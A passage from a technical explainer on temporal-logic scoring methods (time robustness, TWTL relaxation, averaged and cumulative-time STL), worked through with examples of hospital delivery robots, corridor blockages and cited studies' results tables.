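The formula also does not match deliveries to requests. Suppose one patient asks for a medicine at minute 0 and never gets it, and another asks at minute 10 and gets theirs at minute 15. In a shared log, the single delivery satisfies G(requested → F[0,20] delivered) for both requests, and the trace scores 5. With a separate trace for each patient, the scores are −∞ and 15. The log therefore needs either one trace per item or event names that identify the patient.

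### Too early or too late

Some duties have an earliest time as well as a latest one. Silvetti and colleagues mention a rule that staff must measure a patient's blood pressure 10 to 20 minutes after an injection. As a formula, this is G(injected → F[10,20] measured).

A reading at minute 5 comes 5 minutes before the window starts and 15 minutes before it ends, so d is the smaller of −5 and 15, which is −5. For a reading at minute 25, d is the smaller of 15 and −5, which is also −5. The score therefore doesn't distinguish early readings from late ones, although the clinical consequences differ. The early reading may precede the drug's effect, while the late one may leave a dangerous fall in pressure unnoticed for five minutes.

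Readings inside the window can also share a score, as those at minutes 13 and 17 both score 3. The highest possible score is 5, at minute 15, so a reading in the middle of the window scores higher than a more prompt one. A reading cannot come before the injection, so an early one never scores below −10, and any lower score must belong to a late reading.

The simplest remedy is to report both distances, which are −5 and 15 for the early reading and 15 and −5 for the late one. Another is to score F[10,∞) measured and F[0,20] measured separately, but this works only with one reading per injection. If a nurse takes readings at minutes 5 and 25, the first satisfies the upper limit and the second the lower one, so both formulas pass although neither reading fell in the window.

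Even a small positive lower bound can distort the score. With F[0,20] delivered, a medicine that arrives at minute 2 scores 18. If an engineer changes the interval to [1,20], perhaps to filter out accidental button presses, the same delivery scores 1, and the best score goes to an arrival at minute 10.5. Such a filter belongs in the logging software rather than the formula.

### How far the timestamps can move

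Silvetti and colleagues prove that their score is sound, although a score of zero is again compatible with either verdict. The timestamps in a log are rarely exact, because clocks drift and nurses confirm deliveries late, so they also prove a stability theorem: if two traces have the same events in the same order but different timestamps, their scores differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding timestamps.

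If the score is 5, therefore, changes totaling less than 5 minutes cannot alter the verdict. Suppose the nurse in run A actually made the request one minute earlier than logged and received the medicine three minutes later than logged. The trip then took 19 minutes instead of 15, so the slack falls from 5 to 1, which is the largest drop the theorem allows for changes totaling 4 minutes.

The guarantee is conservative, partly because shifts in timing can cancel out. If the request and the delivery both happen five minutes later, the total shift is 10 minutes but the slack doesn't change. Silvetti and colleagues give an example with a request at time 5, a response at time 22 and a window of [10,20]. The score is 3, but the trace complies whenever the response's shift minus the request's shift is between −7 and 3, so both events can shift by any amount if their shifts are similar enough.

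One delay can also change many timestamps. Chatain and Rino (2022), in *Timed Alignments*, compare a process logged at times 1, 2, 5, 9 and 12 with a compliant version at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 11. The changes add up to 3, although a single one-unit delay before the third event explains them all. They therefore define a "delay move", which shifts an event together with everything that depends on it and counts the shift once. If a robot loses a minute at a lift and logs four later events a minute late, the changes add up to 4 minutes, but the delivery loses only one minute of slack.

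Scores also need to be compared with caution because the recursion scores each part of a formula separately, so formulas with the same meaning can get different scores. A ward could write its duty as "F[0,10] delivered or F[10,20] delivered", which means the same as "F[0,20] delivered". A delivery at minute 10 is on the edge of both intervals, so each half scores 0 and the whole formula scores 0. The undivided formula scores 10. Silvetti and colleagues accept such underestimates in exchange for a score that is quick to compute, and the theorems still hold. But wards can compare their scores only if they write the duty in the same way.

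The theorem applies only if events keep their order, and small timestamp errors can change that order. Suppose the drawer must stay locked until delivery, and the log shows the delivery at minute 14 and the drawer opening at minute 15. The requirement locked U[0,20] delivered then scores 6. If the two clocks are each off by a minute and the drawer actually opened first, the score is −∞, the same as if the medicine had never arrived.

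A program computes the score by working from the smallest parts of the formula up to the whole, storing a value for each part at each event. For every event it may have to scan all later ones, so the running time grows with n² × |φ|, where n is the number of events and |φ| is the size of the formula. Memory grows with n × |φ|. Splitting a month's log into thirty days with equal numbers of events reduces the total work by a factor of about thirty.

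### Noise on a drone's schedule

Silvetti and colleagues tested whether a higher score goes with more tolerance to random timing errors. In their toy example, a drone must enter area A between 10 and 20 seconds after the start, area B between 40 and 50 seconds after that, and area C between 20 and 30 seconds after B. They took three compliant flights:

- The first enters the areas at 15, 60 and 85 seconds, in the middle of every window, and scores 5.
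- The second enters them at 17, 61 and 87 seconds and scores 3.
- The third enters them at 13, 61 and 90 seconds. It reaches C 29 seconds after B, one second before the limit, and scores 1.

They then made 1,000 copies of each flight at each noise level, added Gaussian noise to the timestamps, and counted how many copies still complied.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Flight scoring 5 | Flight scoring 3 | Flight scoring 1 |
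|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 s | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 3 s | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 4 s | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 5 s | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 6 s | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The ranking matches the scores except at 5 seconds, where the first two flights differ by less than the sampling error. But three flights and one formula are weak evidence for a general correlation. The score also uses only the tightest of the three windows, so a flight that enters C 29 seconds after B but is otherwise perfectly centred would score 1 too. With noise of 1 second, it would comply about 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the third flight, which is also close to the limit for B.

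A second test shows how cautious the guarantee is. Silvetti and colleagues made 20,000 copies of the flight that scores 3, adding timestamp noise with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Every copy whose timestamps changed by less than 3 seconds in total complied, as the theorem requires, and many with larger changes complied too. If the noise affects only the three entry times, about a fifth of the copies fall within the guaranteed range, but 79 percent complied in the first test at this noise level.

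### A month of simulated hospital deliveries

The larger case study simulates robots that carry medical items from the pharmacy to rooms in Ghent University Hospital. A central coordinator assigns the work. Robots sometimes break down and drop their items, and malicious robots waste the other robots' time with fake repair requests. Silvetti and colleagues simulated one month with 10, 20 or 40 robots, of which none, half or all were malicious.

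Their first requirement is that a robot loads each item within 20 seconds of the item's creation. The second is that delivery follows loading within a window [L,U] that depends on the destination. They set L and U at two standard deviations below and above the average delivery time in runs without breakdowns or malicious robots. The table gives the median score in seconds, with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

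| Robots | Malicious | Loading | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −558 (−55,929 to −178) | −650 (−5,661 to 9) |
| 10 | 5 | −574 (−3,533 to −189) | −1,018 (−7,247 to 8) |
| 10 | 10 | −571 (−2,033 to −201) | −1,507 (−9,772 to 6) |
| 20 | 0 | −21 (−204 to 20) | −316 (−4,059 to 10) |
| 20 | 10 | −109 (−424 to −2) | −698 (−8,275 to 5) |
| 20 | 20 | −203 (−1,093 to −42) | −1,216 (−18,478 to −12) |
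| 40 | 0 | 20 (20 to 20) | −3 (−512 to 15) |
| 40 | 20 | 20 (20 to 20) | −14 (−606 to 13) |
| 40 | 40 | 19 (−23 to 20) | −237 (−1,758 to 4) |

The maximum loading score is 20, which an item gets if a robot loads it at once. With 40 robots and none malicious, at least three quarters of the items get this score. With ten robots, the median item waits more than nine minutes. The first quartile of −55,929 is very different from the values in the rows below it and may be a misprint.

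Silvetti and colleagues report that both scores fall as the share of malicious robots rises. The median delivery score falls at every fleet size, but the median loading score barely changes with ten robots. A fleet that small is already so far behind schedule that fake repair requests make little difference to loading.

The delivery scores need more caution because a delivery can miss its window by being too fast or too slow. The median of −3 with 40 honest robots could come from deliveries three seconds off in either direction. Scores in the thousands almost certainly mean late deliveries, since the trip in the paper's sample trace takes only 52 seconds. The window also reflects how fast the robots are when nothing goes wrong, which may be much faster than a patient needs. These figures leave out items that never arrived, which would score −∞, because the study has one trace for each delivered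 item.

A third requirement is that a robot's next event after a breakdown must be its recovery, within 2,500 seconds. The repair takes 1,800 of those seconds. The median score is between −4,100 and −5,000 seconds in all nine configurations, so having more robots or fewer malicious ones doesn't help much.

All three requirements start with "always", which takes the lowest score in the trace, so a single bad delay determines the result. This can happen even in the trace of one item. Suppose the window is 30 to 70 seconds, a robot loads the item and breaks down, and a second robot loads it 2,000 seconds later and delivers it in 50. The second load scores 20, but the first scores −1,980, so the trace scores −1,980. Silvetti and colleagues say this sensitivity to one severe delay is why the first quartiles are so low while the third quartiles stay near zero.

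The effect is stronger in a log that covers a whole shift. If thirty-nine medicines arrive on time and one arrives an hour late, the shift scores −60 minutes, the same as if all forty had arrived an hour late.

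## Temporal relaxation: how far the deadline would have to move

Temporal relaxation measures how far the deadline would have to move for the robot's behaviour to meet it, whereas time robustness and the event-based score measure how far the behaviour could shift while the deadline stays fixed. For a single delivery, the two approaches give the same result, because moving the deadline 15 minutes later has the same effect as moving the delivery 15 minutes earlier. But a relaxed deadline is itself a requirement, so a planner can aim for it when the original cannot be met, and ward staff can decide whether to accept it.

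### Time window temporal logic

Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, defined a logic whose deadlines are easy to move. Besides "and", "or" and "not", time window temporal logic (TWTL) has these operators:

- Hold: H^d s requires s to stay true for d time units.
- Within: [φ]^[a,b] requires the robot to carry out φ, from start to finish, between times a and b.
- Concatenation: φ₁ · φ₂ requires φ₁ first and φ₂ immediately afterwards.

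Suppose the robot must stay at the bedside for three minutes while the patient takes the medicine, and must finish the whole task within 20 minutes. In TWTL this is [H^3 bedside]^[0,20]. In STL it is F[0,17] G[0,3] bedside, where the engineer has to subtract the three minutes from the deadline to get 17.

Vasile and colleagues relax a formula by replacing each window's deadline b with b+τ, where τ is a whole number that can differ between windows. The hold times and window starts stay the same. A positive τ allows the robot to finish late, and a negative τ requires it to finish early.

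The delivery duty becomes [delivered]^[0,20+τ], and a run's score is the smallest τ with which it complies. The scores are −5 for run A, 1 for run B and 15 for run C, the same as their latenesses. No finite τ is enough for run D. The published algorithm for scoring a log returns −∞ to mark a window that the robot never completed, so a program that sorted runs by this number would rank run D as the earliest delivery.

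A relaxed formula must also be feasible, meaning each window is at least as long as the task inside it. For the three-minute stay, 20+τ must be at least 3, so τ cannot go below −17. When one window is inside another, extending the inner one can require extending the outer one.

A formula with several windows has several values of τ. Vasile and colleagues take the largest as the overall relaxation, as does *Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications* (2020), a paper on multi-robot planning. If the largest τ is zero or less, the run meets every original deadline. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) uses the sum of the τ values instead.

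The largest τ and the sum can have opposite signs. Suppose the robot must collect medicine from the pharmacy within 8 minutes, then deliver it within an 11-minute window that opens one minute after the collection. The two deadlines allow 8 + 1 + 11 = 20 minutes in all. If the robot collects the medicine at minute 12, τ for the collection is 4. If it delivers at minute 16, it has used 3 of the 11 minutes, so τ for the delivery is −8. The largest τ is 4, a violation, while the sum is −4, the lateness of the delivery against minute 20. The sum is the better measure for a chain of steps in which only the final arrival matters to the patient. It is a poor measure for separate patients because early deliveries would offset late ones, as they do in total lateness.

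### Finding the least relaxed plan

When a robot cannot meet its deadlines, the planner must find the route that needs the smallest relaxation. Vasile and colleagues build a single finite automaton that covers all possible deadlines, so the planner does not have to try them one by one. A finite automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them at each new observation, and it accepts a run that leads to a final state.

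For the three-minute stay, the automaton advances one state each time the robot is observed at the bedside. If the robot leaves too soon, the automaton returns to its first state and the robot can try again. An ordinary automaton for a 20-minute window must also track how many attempts still fit before the deadline, so it grows as the deadline gets later. The relaxed automaton allows unlimited attempts, so its construction doesn't use the deadline.

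The planner then combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves. Each state of the combined graph records where the robot is and how much of the task it has done, so a path to a final state is a complete plan. For a single window, the relaxation is the length of the path minus b, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the smallest relaxation. For larger formulas, a recursive procedure works up from the parts, taking the larger relaxation for "and" and for sequences, and the smaller one for "or". The running time depends on the sizes of the formula, the map and the automaton but not on the deadlines, so a 20-hour deadline takes no longer to plan for than a 20-minute one.

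For a single delivery, the deadline therefore has no effect on the plan. The least relaxed plan is the fastest one, whether the medicine is due at minute 20 or minute 5, and a robot that has already missed its deadline still takes the fastest route. This is not guaranteed with several deliveries. If one of them is bound to be 15 minutes late, the largest τ is at least 15, and the others can be up to 15 minutes late without increasing it.

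Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, look for a deadline that a whole system can always meet, rather than one that fits a single run. Their example is a lift that should arrive within 30 seconds of a call but may need 60 after its main motor breaks and a weaker one takes over. Their algorithm uses a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for runs that break a requirement. The algorithm extends the deadline just enough for those runs to comply, then repeats the search until the model checker finds no more violations. They prove that the result is either the tightest deadline that the model always meets or a finding that no such deadline exists.

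They tried the algorithm on a model of a foraging robot that had to return to its resting place within 3 time units. In the first counterexample, the robot alternated forever between scanning for food and moving towards it, so no deadline would have been late enough. This exposed a mistake in the model, since a real robot's battery would run down. After they added a battery to the model, the algorithm moved the deadline from 3 to 20 time units in four rounds.

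Andrew and colleagues also reviewed 419 requirements from eight case studies, including a drone and a lung ventilator, and listed 124 with a time bound that the method could weaken. Weakening most of these would mean setting a later deadline, but for a few it would mean requiring a shorter duration. For example, the ventilator must stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure, and a weakened requirement might guarantee only 90.

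### A relaxation score for signal temporal logic

Buyukkocak and Aksaray added both kinds of change to STL in 2022. Their metric widens "eventually" intervals, at either end, and shortens "always" intervals. It then divides the change by the largest change the user allows, γ × |I|, where |I| is the number of time steps in the original interval and γ is a tolerance the user chooses.

- For "eventually", the score is the number of steps added, divided by γ × |I|. If the condition never holds within the widest interval allowed, the score is 1.
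- For "always", the score is the number of steps removed from both ends together, divided by γ × |I|. Each end can lose at most half of γ × |I|, and if that is not enough, the score is 1.

A score of 0 means the robot met the original requirement. The interval from minute 0 to minute 20 has 21 one-minute steps, so with a tolerance of 1 the deadline can move by up to 21 minutes. The table adds a delivery at minute 50 to the four runs.

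| Run | Arrival | Smallest τ in TWTL | STL relaxation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 15 | −5 | 0 |
| B | minute 21 | 1 | 1/21 ≈ 0.05 |
| C | minute 35 | 15 | 15/21 ≈ 0.71 |
| Extra run | minute 50 | 30 | 1 |
| D | never | none | 1 |

For this duty, the score is the tardiness divided by 21 and capped at 1, so it gives no credit for arriving early. Unlike time robustness in whole steps, it distinguishes a delivery at minute 20 from one at minute 21. It also gives run D a finite score that doesn't depend on when the record ends, provided that the record covers the full tolerance. However, every delivery from minute 41 onwards scores 1, the same as no delivery.

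Dividing by |I| can give the same delay very different scores. A delivery 15 minutes late scores 0.71 if the window was 20 minutes and 0.12 if it was 120 minutes. This may be reasonable if a short window means the task is urgent. But |I| also shrinks when the window starts later. For a blood pressure reading due 10 to 20 minutes after an injection, the interval has only 11 steps, so a reading 11 minutes late scores 1.

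The rule for "always" gives odder results because it can remove time only from the ends of an interval. Suppose a box must stay cold from minute 0 to minute 20. If it is warm for the first five minutes and the last five, the score is 10/21. If it is warm only at minute 10, neither end can lose enough steps to exclude that minute, so the score is 1, the same as if the box had been warm throughout.

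The metric also restricts how engineers can write requirements. It doesn't cover formulas that combine a bare predicate with a timed one, such as "requested → F[0,20] delivered", so a ward would need a separate formula for each request. When one timed operator is nested inside another, only the innermost interval can change. For F[0,17] G[0,3] bedside, the metric can shorten the three-minute stay but cannot extend the 17-minute limit.

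### What the cap does to a planner

Buyukkocak and Aksaray designed the metric for planning, and their planner searches for the route with the lowest score. If a formula joins several tasks with "and", its score is the average of the tasks' scores. A task with a score of 1 cannot raise the average any further, so leaving it undone does not worsen the score, and the planner removes it from the specification. If the medicine cannot arrive before minute 41, the score is the same whether the robot delivers it at minute 41, at midnight or never.

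The planner can also drop a task that is still within its tolerance. Suppose a robot has three deliveries, each with a 20-minute window. The first would arrive 12 minutes late and delay the other two by 5 minutes each, for a total score of 12/21 + 5/21 + 5/21 = 22/21. Skipping the first and making the others on time gives a lower total of 1, so the planner skips it. The first patient then gets no medicine, although it would have arrived 12 minutes late and the tolerance allows 21. With a tolerance of 2, the total for making all three deliveries falls to 22/42, and the planner makes them all.

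One of Buyukkocak and Aksaray's simulations shows that dropping a task can be sensible. A robot had to keep its position x at 5 or more from step 15 to step 25, bring it to −5 or less at some step from 35 to 45, and return it to 5 or more at some step from 75 to 85. It could not do all three. When the planner maximised time robustness, the robot tried to limit the delay to the first task, which made it late for the others, and it failed all three. When the planner minimised temporal relaxation, the robot dropped the first task and completed the other two on time. The score was 0.33 because it dropped one task of three. This plan took 2.3 seconds to compute, against 59.8 seconds for the time robustness plan.

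They also prove that when requirements are joined by "and", the plan will complete at least one of the tasks if the robot could complete at least one on its own. This guarantee is weak for a robot with forty deliveries, because a plan that completes only one would satisfy it.

Their main case study compares the same planning objectives when no task has to be dropped. The robot must visit region A at some step from 32 to 42, stay in region C from step 47 to step 67, and visit region B at some step from 77 to 87. It cannot accelerate fast enough to do all three on time.

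| What the planner optimised | Visit to A | Stay in C | Visit to B | Relaxation score | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal relaxation | step 28 | 53 to 67 | step 89 | 0.277 | 39.2 s |
| Forward time robustness | on time | 59 to 65 | step 95 | 0.465 | 1,118.6 s |
| Backward time robustness | step 21 | 50 to 62 | on time | 0.461 | 632.9 s |

The relaxation scores are weak evidence that the first plan is better, because only its planner was designed to minimise them. The sizes of the timing changes are more informative. The first plan shifts all three tasks by 2 to 6 steps, while the others keep one task on time and shift the remaining two by 8 to 14 steps. In the last plan, the robot visits A 11 steps early. The window has 11 steps, so the visit scores 1, the same as if the robot had never gone there.

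In a single test with one robot and three regions, planning with the tolerance was about 28 times faster than with forward time robustness and 16 times faster than with backward time robustness. Buyukkocak and Aksaray attribute this to counting steps only within the permitted intervals, whereas time robustness needs counters over the whole mission. The tolerance also affects which tasks are dropped.

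### Repairing requirements that conflict

A requirement that contains two times can be repaired in more than one way. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8. The robot can travel only 3.5 metres along each axis in those first 2 seconds, but it must travel 7 metres along one of them. The deadline would have to be extended by at least 1.75 seconds for the robot to arrive in time.

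An older repair method, which Malik reimplemented, moved the deadline but also cut the stay from 8 seconds to 6.2. Malik's method extends "eventually" deadlines first, and shortens "always" intervals only if the longest extension the user permits is not enough. It kept the full 8-second stay and took 0.23 milliseconds, compared with just over a second for the older method. But it extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds, more than eight times what was necessary. Malik describes the extension as sufficient rather than minimal. Such a large extension may be acceptable for a robot that needs a workable plan quickly, but it would be a badly misleading measure of lateness.

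If several requirements conflict, there may be no single best repair. Suppose a robot carries a painkiller and a blood specimen and cannot deliver both on time. It could be 12 minutes late with only the painkiller, 12 minutes late with only the specimen, or 5 minutes late with the painkiller and 6 with the specimen. Each of these plans is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan is better for one delivery without being worse for the other. A plan that is 7 minutes late with the painkiller and 8 with the specimen is not Pareto-optimal, because the 5-and-6 plan is better for both.

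Several 2026 papers look for repairs of this kind. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) scores each correct repair on three measures of desirability and returns the Pareto-optimal set. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) divide the rules for self-driving cars into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and calculate the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable rules that makes a plan possible. They then allow slightly more relaxation and search for Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the risks to different road users.

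One of their simulations shows why the smallest relaxation may not be the best. A car waits at a red light as an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind, and the only way out is an emergency lane that the rules forbid. With the smallest relaxation, the car edges into the lane. The Pareto-optimal plan breaks the lane rule by more but gets the car away from the collision point faster. Similarly, on a ward, the plan that moves deadlines the least in total may delay the patient whom a delay would harm most.

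Wu and Lyu relax distances, though, and leave deadlines unchanged. In a follow-up, *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), they argue that relaxing a time interval can temporarily suspend a requirement, which is undesirable when a car must keep its distance continuously. This objection is weaker for a delivery, which has to happen only once. Andrew and colleagues' method changes one time interval, which the user must choose, and they name Pareto-optimal weakening of several intervals as future work.

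The search is also slow. With three objectives and five levels for each, Wu and Lyu needed 44.8 seconds to solve the 75 optimisation problems for two seconds of driving. By their formula, ten deliveries with five levels each would require about 19.5 million problems. Someone must then choose among the Pareto-optimal plans. Wu and Lyu select the plan closest to the car's normal controls, to avoid assigning preferences to road users. On a ward, a rule like that would determine which patient waits without considering the patients.

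### Who sets the tolerance

Buyukkocak and Aksaray leave the tolerance in their metric to the user, and they set it to 1 for every task in their case studies. The user is likely to be the engineer who configures the planner. But choosing the tolerance means deciding when a late medicine is no longer worth bringing, which requires clinical knowledge.

A single tolerance for all tasks would be a particularly bad choice because the robot would abandon the most urgent deliveries first. With a tolerance of 1 and one-minute steps, the planner can abandon supplies due within 120 minutes once they are 121 minutes late, and adrenaline due within 2 minutes once it is only 3 minutes late.

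Giving each drug its own tolerance solves only part of the problem, because the tolerance also determines how much each minute of delay counts. To keep the adrenaline in the plan until it is an hour late, an engineer would have to set its tolerance to 20. Each minute of delay would then add only 1/60 to its score instead of 1/3, so the planner would be more likely to let it run late. The metric has no setting for a delivery that is both very urgent and still worth making after a long delay.

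Planners with a separate penalty for abandoning a task avoid this. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), a user sends a robot to a supermarket for bread and ice cream. If the robot can't get them there, the penalty is 5 points for buying the bread at a local bakery, 7 for buying the ice cream at the nearest shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream. Kamale and colleagues also let users set penalties for replacing or deleting tasks, and they balance these against relaxing deadlines. A pharmacist could then state directly how bad it is to omit a drug, without making each minute of delay count for less.

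Staff could also set the cut-off by judging examples. Vasile and colleagues give a procedure for learning deadlines from runs that people have labelled positive or negative, choosing each deadline to misclassify as few runs as possible. If nurses labelled past painkiller deliveries as worth making or not, and the cut-off that misclassified the fewest was minute 62, the deadline could move by 42 minutes and the tolerance would be 2.

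The ward has no authority to relax some limits. The ventilator's 120 minutes is a regulatory requirement, and although Andrew and colleagues weaken it to 90 to measure how far a degraded machine falls short, the machine still violates the rule. Dropping a delivery likewise still violates the original specification. Buyukkocak and Aksaray's algorithm returns a relaxed specification without the dropped task, which the robot can satisfy fully. A ward that checked its robots only against the relaxed version would miss the dropped delivery, so it needs to keep the original and alert a nurse whenever the planner removes a task.

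## Measuring how long a requirement held or failed

Some requirements must hold over a period of time, unlike a delivery, which happens at one moment. For example, a hospital robot may have to keep an emergency corridor clear for an hour by moving beds and trolleys out of it. The corridor could be blocked for one minute or fifty, in one stretch or several, and lateness doesn't measure how long or how often this happens.

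The corridor is 2.5 metres wide and counts as clear while at least 1.5 metres of its width is free. The predicate function is the free width minus 1.5 metres, so it is 1 when the corridor is empty and −0.5 when a bed leaves one metre free. A sensor takes a reading every minute from minute 0 to minute 119, and each reading stands for the minute that follows it. The duty is G[0,59] clear, which covers 60 readings.

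| Case | Minutes with a bed in the way | Blocked minutes within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One long blockage | 10 to 24 | 15 |
| Three short blockages | 10 to 14, 30 to 34, 50 to 54 | 15 |
| Overrun | 55 to 74 | 5 |

The first two cases have the same total blocked time, so an emergency team that arrives at a random moment in the hour has a one in four chance of finding a bed in the way in either case. But the team could wait up to 15 minutes behind the long blockage and at most 5 behind a short one. Averaged over all arrival times, the wait is 1.9 minutes in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The overrun tests how each measure handles a violation that continues after the interval ends.

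The scores from earlier sections already disagree about these cases:

| Measure | One long | Three short | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial robustness (metres) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Forward time robustness (minutes) | −14 | −4 | −19 |
| Backward time robustness (minutes) | −14 | −4 | −4 |
| Combined time robustness (minutes) | −7 | −2 | −4 |

Spatial robustness gives them the same score because "always" keeps only the worst reading, so a bed that stood in the corridor for one minute would also score −0.5. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* calls this weakness "locality".

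Time robustness separates the long blockage from the short ones. Under the definition Rodionova and colleagues use, the forward score of a violated "always" has a magnitude one step less than the length of the longest blockage. It doesn't depend on the number of blockages, so a corridor with a single 5-minute blockage would also score −4. The overrun gets the lowest score because the forward count continues past the end of the hour, while the backward count stops at minute 59. The relaxation score, which shortens an "always" interval from its ends, is worse for the short blockages (0.75) than for the long one (0.42).

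### Averages over the hour

Takumi Akazaki and Ichiro Hasuo introduced averaged STL in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, a 2015 paper on falsification, the search for a run that breaks a requirement. An averaged operator averages the ordinary operator's scores over all shorter intervals with the same start. It averages the positive and negative scores separately, so a formula has two values.

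Averaged "eventually" rewards early satisfaction. In the medicine example from the earlier sections, let the score be +1 while the medicine is at the bedside and −1 before that. Run A delivers at minute 15, so F[0,τ] delivered holds for every cut-off τ from 15 to 20. In continuous time that is 5 of the 20 minutes, so the positive value is 0.25, the slack divided by the length of the window. Runs B, C and D all have a positive value of 0 and a negative value of −1. Averaged "eventually" therefore measures slack but does not distinguish one late delivery from another.

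Averaged "always" gives a higher score the longer a requirement holds from the start. In the first two corridors, G[0,τ] clear scores 1 for cut-offs before minute 10 and −0.5 for all later ones, because the minimum stays at −0.5 after the first blockage. Both corridors therefore get a positive value of 1 × 10/60 = 0.17 and a negative value of −0.5 × 50/60 = −0.42. A corridor that a bed blocked only at minute 10 would get the same two values.

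The corridor with a positive value of 0.17 failed its requirement, so a positive value above zero does not guarantee that an "always" requirement held, although it does for "eventually". An engineer can restore this guarantee for "always" by joining the ordinary formula G[0,59] clear to an averaged "always" over the next half hour. The positive value is then above zero only if the corridor was clear for the whole hour, and it grows the longer the corridor stays clear afterwards.

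The average-based robustness of 2019 averages the readings themselves, after scaling each signal to run from −1 to 1. It scores the predicate "signal at least π" as (signal − π)/2. Here an empty minute scores 0.4 and a blocked one −0.2. A plain average over the hour would be (45 × 0.4 − 15 × 0.2)/60 = 0.25, which is positive even though the corridor failed the requirement. The 2019 rule for a violated "always" prevents this by counting every positive score as zero before averaging. The result is −0.2 × 15/60 = −0.05 for both the long blockage and the short ones.

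If "always" holds, the rule instead adds 1 to each score, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. The paper argues that a geometric mean lets even one near-violation have a significant effect, but the effect is small over 60 readings. If the free width falls to 1.55 metres for one minute, the score falls from 0.400 to 0.393, and an ordinary average would give 0.394. Spatial robustness would fall from 1 metre to 5 centimetres. The paper proves that the score's sign still matches the verdict, with zero again inconclusive.

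### How long and how badly

Finkeldei and colleagues designed two measures in 2025 for monitoring traffic rules. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the formulas. Both measures keep the spatial score when "always" holds. When it fails, they use:

- duration: minus the share of readings that violate the requirement
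- duration-severity: the average of the readings, with positive ones counted as zero

The duration measure gives each of the first two corridors −15/60 = −0.25. It scores a satisfied requirement in metres but a violated one as a share of the interval. Duration-severity has the same form as the violated case of average-based robustness, without the scaling, and gives −0.5 × 15/60 = −0.125. A bed that closed the corridor completely for 5 minutes would also score −0.125, because the blockage would be three times as deep and last a third as long. The scores are equal even though an emergency team could squeeze a narrow trolley past the first bed but not the second.

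Neither measure helps much with a missed deadline. For "eventually", the duration measure gives the share of the window in which the condition held. If the condition never held, the measure uses spatial robustness instead, so Run C would get a score in metres, taken from the minutes before its deadline.

Another problem is that these measures average across requirements joined with "and", as well as across time. Suppose the corridor must be clear and lit. If the lights stay on, average-based robustness halves the score for the same blockage, from −0.05 to −0.025. Halder and colleagues object to several averaging measures for this reason, and instead combine time and depth within each predicate.

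They need both quantities because they plan for self-driving cars. In their example, a car leaves its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Spatial robustness gives the same score to two routes that go equally far outside the lane, even though only one returns to it.

Their own score for a blocked minute depends on every later minute of the same blockage. For each later minute, it adds the depth of the violation at that minute to a penalty for the time in between. The score is the largest of these sums, with a minus sign. "Always" then takes the lowest score, as in spatial robustness. If the weight sets the penalty at 2 centimetres of missing width per further minute, the long blockage scores −(0.5 + 14 × 0.02) = −0.78 and the short ones −0.58. A larger weight makes a planner favour short violations over shallow ones, and a smaller weight does the reverse.

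| Measure | One long | Three short | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged "always" (positive and negative values) | 0.17 and −0.42 | 0.17 and −0.42 | 0.92 and −0.04 |
| Average-based robustness | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Duration | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Duration-severity | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.04 |
| Halder and colleagues' combined score | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.88 |

All four averages give the first two corridors the same score, and they rate the overrun as the mildest case because they exclude everything after minute 59. The combined score ranks the overrun last because it includes the time until the blockage ends. But like time robustness, it would give one 5-minute blockage the same score as three 5-minute blockages.

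Time robustness in whole steps gives a blockage of a single reading a score of 0, as it did for run B. This is an exception to Halder and colleagues' statement that all eleven measures in their benchmark give every violation a negative score. The combined score would be negative, at −0.5, because it includes the depth of the violation.

### Requirements on total time

A ward could also decide that some blockage is acceptable and write the limit into the requirement. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one operator to STL for this purpose. The formula C[a,b]^τ φ is true at t if φ holds for at least τ time steps between t+a and t+b, whether or not the steps are consecutive. "The corridor is clear for at least 50 minutes of the hour" becomes C[0,59]^50 clear.

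An upper limit on how long a condition holds has to be written as a lower limit on how long its negation holds. For example, a condition that may hold for at most 10 of 60 minutes must be false for at least 50. Chen and colleagues use this to express the electrical standard IEEE 1547-2018. Within any one-minute window, a generator may push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total, above 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and above 1.3 times for 16. The voltage may never exceed twice the nominal peak.

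An STL formula can express such a total when time is counted in whole steps, although they hold that none can. The formula would list every set of 50 minutes out of the 60 and require the corridor to be clear throughout at least one set. There are about 75 billion such sets, so the practical advantage of the new operator is brevity.

Chen and colleagues' score for the operator follows from the long formula. Under the usual rules, each set of 50 minutes gets the score of its worst minute, and the whole formula gets the score of the best set. The result is the 50th largest of the 60 readings, which matches their definition. In one of their examples, a condition must hold for four steps, and the seven readings score 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3, although the paper prints 4.

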